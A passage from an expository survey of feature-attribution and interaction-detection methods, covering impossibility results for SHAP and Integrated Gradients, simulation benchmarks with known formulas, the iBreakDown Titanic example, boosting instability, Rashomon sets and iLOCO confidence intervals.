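*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the most general negative result about attributions. The result concerns a user who tries to infer from a feature's attribution for one case how the model would respond if that feature changed a little. It covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for efficiency, with the average prediction over the reference cases as the reference value. Linearity, as the paper defines it, means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the case.

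An example with one feature shows how the proof works. The feature's values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the person whose prediction is being explained has a value of 5. Between 4 and 6, one model outputs $x - 5$ and another outputs $5 - x$, so both output 0 at 5 and average 0 over that interval. Both average −5 over the other 80 per cent of the population, which makes their overall average −4. Completeness therefore requires the attribution to be 0 − (−4) = +4 for both models, and the user cannot tell from this score whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output.

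The theorem generalises this construction. Suppose the user has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the case. Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers when one hypothesis is true, and specificity is the guaranteed rate when the other is true. For any rule based on the attributions, the two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem requires some reference cases to lie outside the interval. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

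Interaction scores do not solve this problem. Each model in the example uses only one feature, so under baseline or marginal replacement every interaction is zero. A complete set of n-Shapley values would be +4 and zeros for both models. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the theorem from single features to how a model depends on groups of features.

The guarantee covers the worst case in a large class of models, which might not be typical of real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time at the point they study. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature.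 SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

An interaction score can still be accurate for what it measures. In the two-factor risk model, the baseline scores reproduce all four possible outputs. The theorem does not apply there because a yes-or-no feature has no nearby values. With continuous features, the same scores determine the output at four corners but do not constrain it in between.

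The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises it as showing that desirable properties of attributions contradict each other, but these two properties are compatible, since SHAP satisfies both. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

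Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP succeeds on any hypothesis if the possible models contain no interactions. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' result, even though the rising and falling models contain no interactions, if the theorem refers to the Shapley values at all inputs. In the example, the slope cannot be inferred from a single value of +4, but a plot of the values for people between 4 and 6 would rise for one model and fall for the other. This is a good reason to plot scores across many cases before interpreting any one of them. For pairwise scores, Enouen and Liu prove in a second theorem that Faith-Shap of order two succeeds on every hypothesis only if no possible model has an interaction among three or more features.

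Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations when the question covers a whole region. In their example, checking whether any small change to ten features could move the output by more than 1 per cent takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for a detection rate above 90 per cent, even assuming a limit on how steep the model can be. A question about two specific changes takes far fewer. To learn whether lowering a patient's blood pressure by 10 points would change the predicted benefit of lowering their weight by 5 kilograms, an analyst needs four predictions: for the patient as they are, with each change alone, and with both.

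## Simulations in which the true interactions are known

With real data, nobody knows which features interact in the process that produced them. In a simulation, the researcher writes the formula that generates the data and can check every interaction score against it. If a score disagrees with the formula, the method may have made an error, or it may have correctly described a model that learned the formula badly. A good simulation therefore tests the method twice, once on the formula itself, used in place of a model, so that every error comes from the method, and once on a model fitted to data from the formula, where the model's errors also affect the scores.

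*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the model itself can affect an explanation. Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 cases from a formula with no interactions. An additive model trained on these cases had a root mean squared error of 0.02, while a neural network with two layers of 512 units had 0.14 and a much smaller network had 0.46. Neural networks mix all their inputs in every layer, so they tend to learn interactions that the formula lacks. Tan and colleagues then explained both networks with partial dependence and with distillation, which trains an additive model to imitate the network. The curves for the two networks differed clearly, although the data came from one formula. Additive curves can match this formula almost perfectly, so the deviations had to come from the networks.

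### Eight formulas, each tested twice

Oh, who proposed the labels for redundant and gated features, ran every simulation at both levels. The simulations used eight formulas with up to eight features. One formula is additive, and the others include a single product, two products, a three-way product, an exclusive-or rule and a product that applies only when a third feature is high. Oh fitted a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, to 3,000 cases with little noise, and repeated this with five random seeds.

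For each of 20 people, Oh ranked the 28 possible pairs by the size of their scores, selected as many top-ranked pairs as the formula has true pairs, and recorded the share of those selected that were true. This share, averaged over the seven formulas with interactions, is the local precision in the table. The H-statistic gives one ranking per model, so its column shows global precision.

| What the method explained | n-Shapley values | SHAP interaction values | Oh's pair score | H-statistic |
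|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | 1.00 | not applicable | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | not applicable | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The n-Shapley values made no errors on the formulas, where pairs without an interaction score exactly zero. The false pairs in the other rows therefore came from the fitted models. On the additive formula, for example, the largest spurious n-Shapley score was about 4 per cent of the output's standard deviation for the tree models and 1 per cent for the neural network. A score this small can still outrank a true pair for one person, because the marginal interaction of a product is close to zero when either feature is near its average. With scores averaged over people, all three local methods ranked the true pairs first for every formula and every model, so a list of interactions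 from a single prediction is less reliable than one averaged over many.

The H-statistic did far worse on two of the models. Its precision on the neural network was 0.15, not much better than the about 0.06 expected from a random ranking. Oh does not explain this, but a likely cause is the statistic's denominator, which exaggerates interactions between irrelevant features. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates this on a random forest fitted to a standard test formula. The usual H-statistic found the true pair but also many strong interactions among noise features, which disappeared when the statistic was calculated without the denominator. Oh's random forests did not have this problem, so it probably depends on how a particular model treats irrelevant features.

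Adding irrelevant features made surprisingly little difference to how many true interactions were detected. Oh hid five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features and ranked the candidates by score. With SHAP interaction values, the top five included 80 per cent of the true pairs with 10 features, 84 per cent with 100 and 74 per cent with 200. Since a fifth of the pairs were missed even with 10 features, competition between several true interactions seems to matter more than the number of candidates.

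### Naming the mechanism

The OR and AND rules in the previous section had equal interaction scores but opposite mechanisms. Oh tested whether such mechanisms could be identified from the scores in fitted models. With only a feature's main effect and its pair score, amplified and reversed effects could be identified almost every time, but substitution could not be distinguished from gating (accuracy 0). This was true of both n-Shapley values and SHAP interaction values. The zero follows from the design of the test, as the OR and AND rules showed.

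Oh's labels, which also use the effect of the remaining features, were correct in 74 per cent of substitution cases and 76 per cent of gating cases. The improvement comes from including this effect, however it is computed. Adding the attributions of the remaining features to n-Shapley values raised their overall accuracy from about 0.50 to between 0.88 and 0.91, slightly above the 0.86 to 0.88 of Oh's own method.

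Labels on fitted models agreed with labels on the formulas 95 per cent of the time when the threshold for a relevant effect was a tenth of the output's standard deviation, but only 60 to 70 per cent of the time when it was a hundredth. When one feature was a near-copy of another, XGBoost relied mainly on one of them. The other was labelled "inactive" instead of "redundant" in 72 per cent of cases, which was correct for the model but not for the data.

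Oh then applied the labels to real data, where no formula exists to check them. In random forests trained on four datasets, Oh paired attributions from the same dataset that had the same sign and differed by at most 10 per cent. Depending on the dataset, 45 to 57 per cent of these pairs had different labels. For two wines, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it acted almost entirely by itself in one wine, while the remaining features amplified its effect in the other. The comparison covers only 812 of 3,360 attributions, because Oh left out inactive features and unstable labels. Even so, it shows that the ambiguity in the two-factor risk model, where quite different models gave the same Shapley values, also occurs in practice.

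In the random forest trained on a dataset of medical insurance charges, smoking by itself raised the predicted charge for smokers by about $18,800. The interaction between smoking and their other features added $7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and subtracted $8,804 for those below 30. In total, smoking still raised the predicted charge in both groups, by roughly $26,000 in the heavier group and $10,000 in the other. The figure for the heavier group comes from seven people.

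As a check, Oh changed each person's smoking status and compared the change in the prediction with smoking's effect in context. The correlation was 0.96, but the two calculations are almost the same, because the method replaces a person's status with one drawn from the data, which either flips it or leaves it unchanged. An earlier version reported almost no standalone effect of smoking, which Oh now attributes to a faulty scoring rule.

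Across six datasets and six types of model, interactions made up 42 to 79 per cent of the explained effect. These shares are probably too high, because Oh measures the size of the interaction separately for each background case, so positive and negative values cannot cancel, but averages the standalone effect before measuring its size. How often interactions were active varied mostly by dataset. In the California house-price data, where location features act together, interactions were active for 78 to 90 per cent of features and cases, compared with 7 to 17 per cent in two datasets with many yes-or-no columns.

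Oh's study is a single-author preprint, and only one of its eight formulas has correlated features. Its ranking of the methods needs to be confirmed on other designs, although the difference between formulas and fitted models should recur wherever a model learns interactions that are not in the data.

### One score per feature in a model with interactions

Earlier simulations mostly tested methods whose explanations have no term for interactions. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 random formulas that varied in the number of features, the number and order of interactions, and the degree of nonlinearity. They tested SHAP and its conditional version SHAPR, partial dependence, and two methods that fit a linear model around the explained case, LIME and MAPLE.

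These methods score each feature separately, but a formula may have one term that depends on two features. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up the scores of all features that share a term. For $g(x_1,x_2) + h(x_3)$, they compare the sum of the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the contribution of $g$, and the score for $x_3$ with that of $h$. For every method, the disagreement between the scores and the true contributions grew with the number of features and with the number and order of interactions. SHAP was the most accurate, and SHAPR did much worse. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all of these methods eventually fail, especially when features interact.

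For SHAP, this seems to be more a problem of computation than of interactions. Exact Shapley values under marginal replacement would pass the test with no error. Since $g$ involves only $x_1$ and $x_2$, their Shapley values must sum to the contribution of $g$ minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back. SHAP's errors must therefore come from approximating the values, which gets harder as formulas become more complex. The test uses only the sum of the two values, so it cannot show whether a method divides $g$ sensibly between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

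Carmichael and Scheirer also trained models with a known additive structure on real data. On three tabular datasets, SHAP's average error was at most 0.003, measured as a cosine distance, where 0 means the estimated and true contributions are in the same proportions. Partial dependence had errors between 0.28 and 0.82, and LIME between 0.06 and 0.95. On images of handwritten digits, SHAP's error rose to 0.049. They found that a method's scores could add up to accurate predictions without being accurate themselves, so an accurate sum is weak evidence that the individual scores are right.

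Tan and colleagues looked at the division itself. They added three interaction terms to their additive formula, including $x_1x_2$ and $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. They trained a network on 50,000 cases and compared partial dependence, distilled curves and averaged SHAP values. In theory, the curve for $x_4$ should pick up the average of its interaction term over $x_3$:

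$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[|X_3|^{2|x_4|}\bigr] = \frac{1}{2|x_4|+1}$$

This adds 1 to the curve at $x_4 = 0$ but only a third at either end, and all three methods approximately reproduced the resulting peak. The curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ did not show their interaction, as in the earlier product model with means of 0. The methods absorbed the interactions in slightly different ways, and Tan and colleagues consider all the results valid.

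### Groups of features and a test for spurious interactions

An explanation can also sort the features into groups and give each group one score. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, do this with a method called iSHAP. It creates many artificial cases by giving a random half of the features the person's values and drawing the others from the data. For each pair, a t-test then checks whether the average joint effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects. Two features can share a group only if a chain of significant pairs connects them. Among the groupings that remain, iSHAP looks for the one that minimises

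$$\Bigl(f(x) - \sum_{G} v(G)\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{G} \frac{|G|(|G|-1)}{2}$$

where the sums run over the groups $G$ and the average prediction is set to zero. The first part measures how much of the prediction the groups miss when the method treats them as separate, and the second is a penalty for every pair inside a group. The groups' final scores are Shapley values, with groups as the players.

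Xu and colleagues tested iSHAP on random formulas with 4 to 100 independent features, explaining the formulas directly. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the true groups and reports few false ones. iSHAP was more accurate than n-Shapley values on formulas with up to ten features, beyond which n-Shapley values took more than ten minutes per explanation. The t-test raised iSHAP's F1 score by 47 per cent in the fast version of the search and by 20 per cent in the exhaustive version. Because no model was fitted, the spurious interactions the test removed came from sampling noise and chance.

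The comparison favours iSHAP in two ways. Every feature in the formulas belongs to exactly one group, as iSHAP assumes. Xu and colleagues also had to turn n-Shapley values into groups, by taking the sets with the largest interactions. Suppose one term is $x_1x_2x_3$, each feature has a mean of 1.5, and the person has a value of 2 for each. The marginal interaction of all three is $0.5^3 = 0.125$, while each pair has $1.5 \times 0.5^2 = 0.375$. Both numbers are correct, but the pairs rank above the true group and would count as errors. Scoring pairs instead of whole groups reduces this problem, and iSHAP kept its advantage when Xu and colleagues did this.

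The t-test averages each pair's interactions over contexts, so it can wrongly rule out pairs whose average interaction is zero, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. In the alarm rule with five warning signs, every pair's interactions average zero, so iSHAP would treat all five signs as separate.

One test of iSHAP, on seven real datasets, used the explanations of two cases to predict the model's output for a mixture of their features. For a credit dataset, iSHAP explained about 90 per cent of the variance, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for SHAP, n-Shapley values and LIME. But the test only included mixtures in which each of iSHAP's groups came from a single case, so larger groups make the task easier. If all the features formed one group, the only permitted mixtures would be the two original cases, and the predictions would be perfect.

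### Correlated features and many candidate pairs

In one experiment, Tan and colleagues altered real data on bicycle rentals by doubling the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18. They retrained a network, and its curve for temperature showed the expected bump. So did the curve for "feeling temperature", a separate column whose correlation with temperature is 0.99. The network may have used both columns to predict the extra rentals, or the explanation may be wrong. The experiment cannot distinguish between these causes because it has no test on a known formula.

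The random forest in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* is a clearer case. The formula used to simulate the data simply adds the effects of two of the features, but when their correlation was about 0.92, the forest's unnormalized H-statistic showed a moderate interaction between them. The statistic would be zero for the formula itself at any correlation, because partial dependence recovers sums exactly. The forest must therefore have learned a joint effect that does not exist, probably because it had few cases in which the two features differed.

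Conditional replacement does not necessarily improve detection. In Oh's correlated design, it detected the true pair less accurately than marginal replacement did. Its precision was 0.79 on random forests and 0.84 on XGBoost.

Statistical tests can control false positives better than raw scores do. Herbinger and colleagues developed a test called PINT and ran it 1,000 times on data in which correlation made a spurious interaction between two particular features likely. It detected nonexistent interactions in at most 5 per cent of runs, the rate it was set to allow, but weak true interactions became harder to detect as the correlation increased. *SAILS* (2026), which builds on accumulated local effects, correctly found no interaction for a noise feature that was strongly correlated with the feature of interest. Higher-order interactions slightly raised its false-positive rate.

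A benchmark has to vary correlation and interaction independently to separate their effects. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) does this with one setting for the correlation between all features and another for the weight of the interaction relative to the additive part. It excludes datasets in which more than 60 per cent of the columns are binary, since methods that draw curves hardly differ on those.

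With many features, even a low error rate per pair produces many false interactions. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would give about 61 false positives if there were no interactions. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) includes simulations of this size, some with correlated features and some without any interactions. Its method, LENS, looks for interacting pairs in one third of the data and confirms them in another third. The paper compares LENS with several methods, including DIAMOND, which adds artificial copies of the features to estimate how many pairs appear by chance. On DIAMOND's own ten test formulas, 7 to 10 per cent of the pairs it reported were false, well within its limit of 20 per cent.

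### What a known formula cannot settle

A formula determines which features share a term, but the size of their interaction depends on how interaction is defined. For a product, Oh uses the interaction under marginal replacement as the reference value. The n-Shapley values had a correlation of 0.98 with this reference on the formulas, which confirms that the software works correctly under that definition. The conditional interaction of −1.6 for $x_1 + x_2$ in the previous section would count as a false positive in such a benchmark, and simulations cannot be used to choose between the definitions.

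Simulations also cannot show how common their conditions are in practice. Many use few interactions and little noise. For example, *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) tests for pairs using an outcome that depends on two interacting features, with independent, irrelevant features added. Bordt and von Luxburg's random forest for income relied on interactions of much higher order, and Carmichael and Scheirer expect typical neural networks to contain more interactions, and higher-order ones, than their own formulas do. The precision of 0.94 on Oh's formulas therefore cannot be used to estimate the precision on a hospital's data.

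The developers of a method often choose the formulas used to test it, as with iSHAP. Some methods have not been tested this way at all; *IMEX* (Massi, 2026), for example, proposes an interaction score but leaves its validation to future work. Benchmarks not tied to one method are a better basis for comparison. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides models built to match their synthetic data exactly, which removes training error and isolates one kind of behaviour at a time, but the models are simple.

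Planting known interactions in real data preserves more of its complexity. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) does this for audits that ask language models to answer questions as people with different combinations of attributes. It uses three models' real answers to generate datasets that keep the real main effects but have no interactions. It then shifts the answers for a few combinations by a known amount, so the researchers can count how many of the shifts a method finds and how many of the interactions it reports are false. One version rounds the answers to the points of a questionnaire scale to test whether coarse measurement affects detection. Another copies an interaction pattern between gender identity and sexual orientation from the real answers instead of using an invented one.

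## Models trained on real data

Without a known formula, researchers can still test whether different methods agree about a prediction, whether the scores match what the model does when its inputs change, and whether refitting the model gives the same scores. These tests can reveal disagreement and instability, but not which attribution correctly describes the process that generated the data.

### A boy on the Titanic

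Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, gave an early example of such disagreement. They trained a random forest on age, sex and ticket class to predict whether a Titanic passenger survived. For a two-year-old boy in second class, the forest predicted a 96.4 per cent chance of survival. They explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down, a method that sets the features to the passenger's values one at a time, in a fixed order, and records how much the average prediction changes at each step.

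| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down, in the order sex, class, age | Break Down, in the order sex, age, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Class | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

The boy's age has a negative effect in LIME and a positive one in SHAP. The effect of travelling in second class is −7 percentage points if Break Down adds class before age, and +48 points if it adds class last.

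Both Break Down columns describe the forest correctly. Most passengers were adults, and for adult men second class slightly lowers the average prediction. For two-year-old boys it greatly raises the prediction, because the forest predicts much lower survival for small children in the other classes, mainly third. The difference between the two effects of class, 48.0 − (−6.6) = 54.6 points, is the interaction of age and class once sex is known. SHAP averages over all six orders, so its value for class falls between these two effects.

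LIME's figures are harder to compare because they are coefficients of a linear model fitted to artificial cases near the boy and don't add up to the prediction. All three also have the opposite sign to SHAP's. LIME's figure for being male is positive, although women on the Titanic survived at much higher rates. The figures may refer to the probability of death instead of survival, which would reverse all three signs even without any interaction. This is only an inference from the signs.

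### How iBreakDown selects a pair

Gosiewska and Biecek's remedy is iBreakDown, which allows two features to enter the explanation together. It works as follows:

1. Set one feature to the person's value in every case and record how much the average prediction changes. Repeat this for each feature.
2. Do the same for each pair of features, and subtract the two single-feature changes. The remainder is the pair's interaction under marginal replacement. (The paper's formulas use the notation for conditional averages, but the algorithm averages marginally.)
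3. Sort all the single-feature changes and interactions into one list by absolute size.
4. Go down the list and accept each feature or pair whose members are all still unused.
5. Make the accepted items known in that order, and record how much each one moves the average prediction.

For the boy, age and class enter as a pair and contribute +53.5 points. This figure combines their main effects with their interaction, and Gosiewska and Biecek leave separating them to future work. All the contributions must still sum to about 55.6 points, so sex now contributes only about +2, compared with −19 when it came first. Being male therefore hardly affects the forest's prediction for a small child in second class. Sex must also interact with the other features, but the explanation shows only one interaction.

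Under steps 3 and 4, a pair can enter only if its interaction is larger than the single-feature change of each member. In the two-factor risk model, the single changes under marginal replacement were 1.5 each and the interaction was 2, so iBreakDown would report one joint term of 5. If the two factors were independent, the single changes would be 2.25 each and the interaction 1.25. iBreakDown would then report 2.25 for one factor and 3.5 for the other, without indicating an interaction, although the model and the person are the same.

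The algorithm also has no minimum size for an interaction, so two features that barely affect the prediction can enter as a pair if their interaction, though tiny, is larger than their single-feature changes.

Gosiewska and Biecek also propose running Break Down with many random feature orders and reporting the interquartile range of each feature's contributions as the explanation's uncertainty. This range measures how much a feature's contribution depends on which other features are already known. The model and the case stay fixed, so the range is not a sampling error, and for an additive model it would be zero even with little training data.

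### Recounting the benchmark

To find out how common interactions are, Gosiewska and Biecek used 28 classification datasets from OpenML, a public repository. On each dataset, they trained a random forest and three boosted-tree models with maximum tree depths of 1, 2 and 3. They ran iBreakDown on 50 cases per model, which gave 5,600 explanations. They state that about 71 per cent of these contain interactions, and conclude that additive explanations were not reliable enough in most cases.

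Their own tables give a much lower figure. The tables list, for each dataset and model, how many explanations had no interactions, one, two and so on. Adding up the counts gives these totals.

| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 | Share | Datasets with any, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 | 14.6% | 8 |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 | 33.3% | 23 |
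| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 | 46.4% | 25 |
| Random forest | 715 | 51.1% | 26 |

The total is 2,036 of 5,600, or 36.4 per cent. Without the depth-1 models it is 43.6 per cent. The closest match to the published figure of 71 per cent is the share of dataset and model combinations with at least one interaction, which is 82 of 112, or 73 per cent. The source of the published figure is therefore unclear.

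Even a correct count would not show how often additive explanations mislead, because iBreakDown misses interactions that are smaller than either feature's separate contribution and can flag interactions too small to matter.

The 205 flags for depth-1 models are surprising because these models should have no interactions. Each tree splits once and so uses only one feature, which makes the sum of the trees additive. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the flags to correlations in the data. But correlation alone cannot be the cause, because with marginal averaging, an additive function has zero interaction however correlated its features are.

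The output scale is a more likely cause. Boosted classifiers usually add up their trees in log-odds, so converting the sum to a probability can create interactions large enough to be flagged. This is an inference, because the paper does not state which scale the benchmark used, but the Titanic explanations were on the probability scale.

The scale may not explain all the flags, which are very unevenly distributed. iBreakDown flagged all 50 depth-1 explanations for the spambase, electricity and bank-marketing datasets, 42 for a breast cancer dataset, 13 across four others and none for the remaining 20. Rerunning these models on the log-odds scale would help to test this, because every true interaction would then be zero and any remaining flags would have to come from rounding errors or from how the software orders ties.

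The tables also show that the number of interactions found depends heavily on the model. For the MagicTelescope dataset, iBreakDown found no interactions in the depth-2 model, at least four in every explanation of the depth-3 model, and a single interaction in 24 of the 50 random forest explanations. Gosiewska and Biecek mention large differences in accuracy between models only for the monks-problems-2 dataset, so the telescope models were probably about equally accurate.

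### Retraining boosted trees

If a different type of model can change an explanation this much, retraining the same type with another random seed might change it too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) tested this for boosted trees in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. They studied SHAP values for single features, not interactions, but the mechanism they describe probably affects interactions as well.

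Boosting trains trees in sequence, each on the errors left by the earlier trees. Suppose features A and B are strongly correlated and the first tree happens to split on A. This split removes part of the signal that both features carry. According to Caraker and colleagues, the remaining errors give A a slight advantage, so later trees tend to split on it again. Over many trees, A accumulates most of the importance, although B would have predicted almost as well. Caraker and colleagues call this first-mover bias.

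To measure its effect, they repeated the whole training procedure 50 times, ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value each time, and computed the average rank correlation between repetitions. A value of 1 means the ranking never changed. They compared a single tuned model with two ways of averaging SHAP values over independently trained models. The simpler way retrains the same model with different random seeds. The other, DASH, trains 200 models with varied settings, keeps the accurate ones, and averages the SHAP values of up to 30 that rely on different features.

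| Data | Single tuned model | Average over random seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, correlation of 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The breast cancer data have 30 features, and 21 pairs of them have correlations above 0.9 in absolute value, because the radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus measure nearly the same thing. Rankings from two runs of the standard workflow on these data had an average correlation of only 0.376. The real-data runs all used the same data split, so this instability comes entirely from choices made in training, and new data would add more instability. In the house-price data, which have only eight features and weaker correlations, averaging made no significant difference.

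The evidence for the mechanism is good but incomplete. In a simulated group of five equally important features, the top feature's share of importance grew steadily as one model added trees, and stayed flat when Caraker and colleagues spread the same number of trees over independent models. They also cite a single model with about 15,000 trees, which had the least stable rankings at every correlation level. However, it was already the least stable when the features were uncorrelated, at 0.955 compared with 0.972 for the tuned model, and it predicted less accurately. Competition between correlated features therefore can't explain all of its instability.

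Stable rankings are not necessarily correct. A random forest scored 0.922 for stability on the breast cancer data, almost as high as DASH, but Caraker and colleagues report that removing features hardly changed its attributions. In their simulations, they define the true importance of correlated features as equal shares, which averaging tends to produce. They acknowledge that attributing importance only to A is legitimate for a model that uses only A.

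The same competition could move an interaction from one pair of features to another. Suppose the outcome depends on the product of A and C, and B is nearly a copy of A. Some refits would learn an interaction between A and C, and others between B and C. Averaging over the refits would give each pair about half the interaction. This average would be stable, but few individual models would contain two half-sized interactions. An analyst who looked only at A and C might conclude that the interaction had disappeared after refitting, when it had moved to B and C.

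Caraker and colleagues found some sign of such trouble when they added a product, a square and a sine curve to their simulated formula. At a correlation of 0.9, DASH's stability fell from 0.977 to 0.887, and the single tuned model's fell from 0.958 to 0.811. They suggest that the models learned different interactions, in which case averaging their SHAP values adds noise instead of cancelling out arbitrary choices.

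### Interactions across equally accurate models

Retraining produces only some of the models that fit the data well. The full collection, called the Rashomon set, contains every model whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's loss. In *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much an interaction can vary across the models in this set.

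Their score is based on permutation importance. Let $\varphi_i$ be the rise in the model's loss when independent random values replace feature $i$, and let $\varphi_{ij}$ be the rise when they replace both features. The interaction score is

$$\mathrm{FIS}_{ij} = \varphi_{ij} - \varphi_i - \varphi_j$$

This score depends on correlation between the features as well as interaction. For the earlier product model with means of 1 and squared error, shuffling both features raised the error by 6 and shuffling either one alone raised it by 4, so the score is 6 − 4 − 4 = −2. Suppose instead that the model is the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and matches the outcome except for noise, and that the features have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Shuffling one feature raises the squared error by 2, and shuffling both together, so that each pair of values stays intact, raises it by 7.2. The score is 7.2 − 2 −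 2 = +3.2, although the model has no interaction.

Li and colleagues applied the score to models that predict reoffending, using records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their reference model was a small neural network, and the tolerance was 0.05. They looked for equally accurate models by retraining the network with new random seeds, perturbing its weights, or multiplying its inputs by factors that they gradually changed until the loss exceeded the tolerance. The table gives the lowest and highest scores they found for five pairs, in units of 0.00001.

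| Pair | New random seeds | Perturbed weights | Rescaled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and race | −0.8 to 0.6 | −26 to 11 | −89 to 207 |
| Age and prior offences | −1.0 to 1.2 | −17 to 14 | −122 to 198 |
| Age and gender | −2.0 to 1.7 | −11 to 14 | −178 to 134 |
| Age and juvenile offences | −1.3 to 0.8 | −19 to 14 | −167 to 250 |
| Age and current charge | −1.2 to 1.6 | −30 to 35 | −257 to 268 |

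Every range includes zero, so even the sign of these interactions depends on the model. The ranges from rescaled inputs are roughly 85 to 200 times as wide as those from new random seeds. Li and colleagues consider the wider ranges better because they cover more of the Rashomon set. They are better for checking whether some acceptable model could rely on an interaction or avoid it. Someone who wants to know what will happen when a developer retrains the model needs the narrow ranges, because ordinary training would not normally produce a network with deliberately distorted inputs.

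The scores in this table are also small. The largest, 0.0027, is about 5 per cent of the tolerance, so these interactions contribute little to the network's accuracy, and a model could gain or lose any of them without a noticeable change in accuracy. This supports Li and colleagues' main claim that accuracy does not determine which features interact.

According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), researchers who conduct such studies hope that at least some of the models in the set reflect the data-generating process. Searching the set cannot confirm this. Li and colleagues ran such a search on simulated data, starting from a network whose weights were a poor guide to the true interactions. A standard detection method scored 0.56 on this network, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within the Rashomon set, the range of scores exceeded the detection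 threshold for every pair they examined, including one that does not interact in the formula that generated the data. Finding an accurate model in which two features interact is therefore weak evidence that they interact in the world.

The sampling method affects what a range means. Li, Barnard and Deng, in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, propose that a sampler return a small set of accurate models with diverse attributions. Such a sample is good for finding disagreement, but it can't be used to estimate how often refitting would produce a given interaction, because the sampling favours unusual models. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) plots pairwise attributions separately for each sampling method and tolerance, on credit data among others, so readers can see how much both choices affect the results.

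### Confidence intervals for an interaction

A range across models has no error rate attached. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, developed an interaction score with confidence intervals. The name stands for "interaction leave-one-covariate-out", a covariate being a feature. Let $\Delta_j$ be the increase in prediction error when one retrains the model without feature $j$, and $\Delta_{jk}$ the increase when one retrains it without both $j$ and $k$. Then

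$$\mathrm{iLOCO}_{jk} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k - \Delta_{jk}$$

If two features matter only as a pair, removing either one destroys the whole effect, so the two separate losses count it twice and the joint loss counts it once. With squared error and the product model $x_1x_2$, where both features are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, all three losses equal 1, and the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Because the method retrains the model without the features, it never has to evaluate a model on artificial combinations of values. (Little and colleagues also give a general formula for larger sets. Applied to a pair, it returns the same number with the opposite sign.)

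The iLOCO paper interprets a positive score as an important interaction and a negative score as a pair of correlated features that are both important. But when a model has only two features, iLOCO with squared error equals the quantity that DIP splits up, which is the features' joint predictive power minus their two individual predictive powers. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ therefore scores −2.88 when the features have a correlation of 0.8, which fits this interpretation, but +0.32 when the correlation is −0.8, which does not.

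The score for a pair also includes larger interactions. For independent features and squared error, it equals the total variance of all terms that contain both features. In a simulation whose only interaction was among three features, Faith-Shap and a version of iLOCO each ranked one particular pair of those features first about a quarter of the time. A method that credits the three-way interaction equally to its three pairs would rank each pair first about a third of the time. The inclusion of larger interactions may therefore explain the result, which Little and colleagues attribute to instability and poor calibration.

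The simpler way to compute an interval splits the data in half. One half serves to train four models: the full one, one without $j$, one without $k$ and one without both. Each case in the other half then yields its own interaction score from the four models' errors. The interval is the mean of these scores plus or minus a multiple of their standard error:

$$\bar{s} \pm z_{\alpha/2}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

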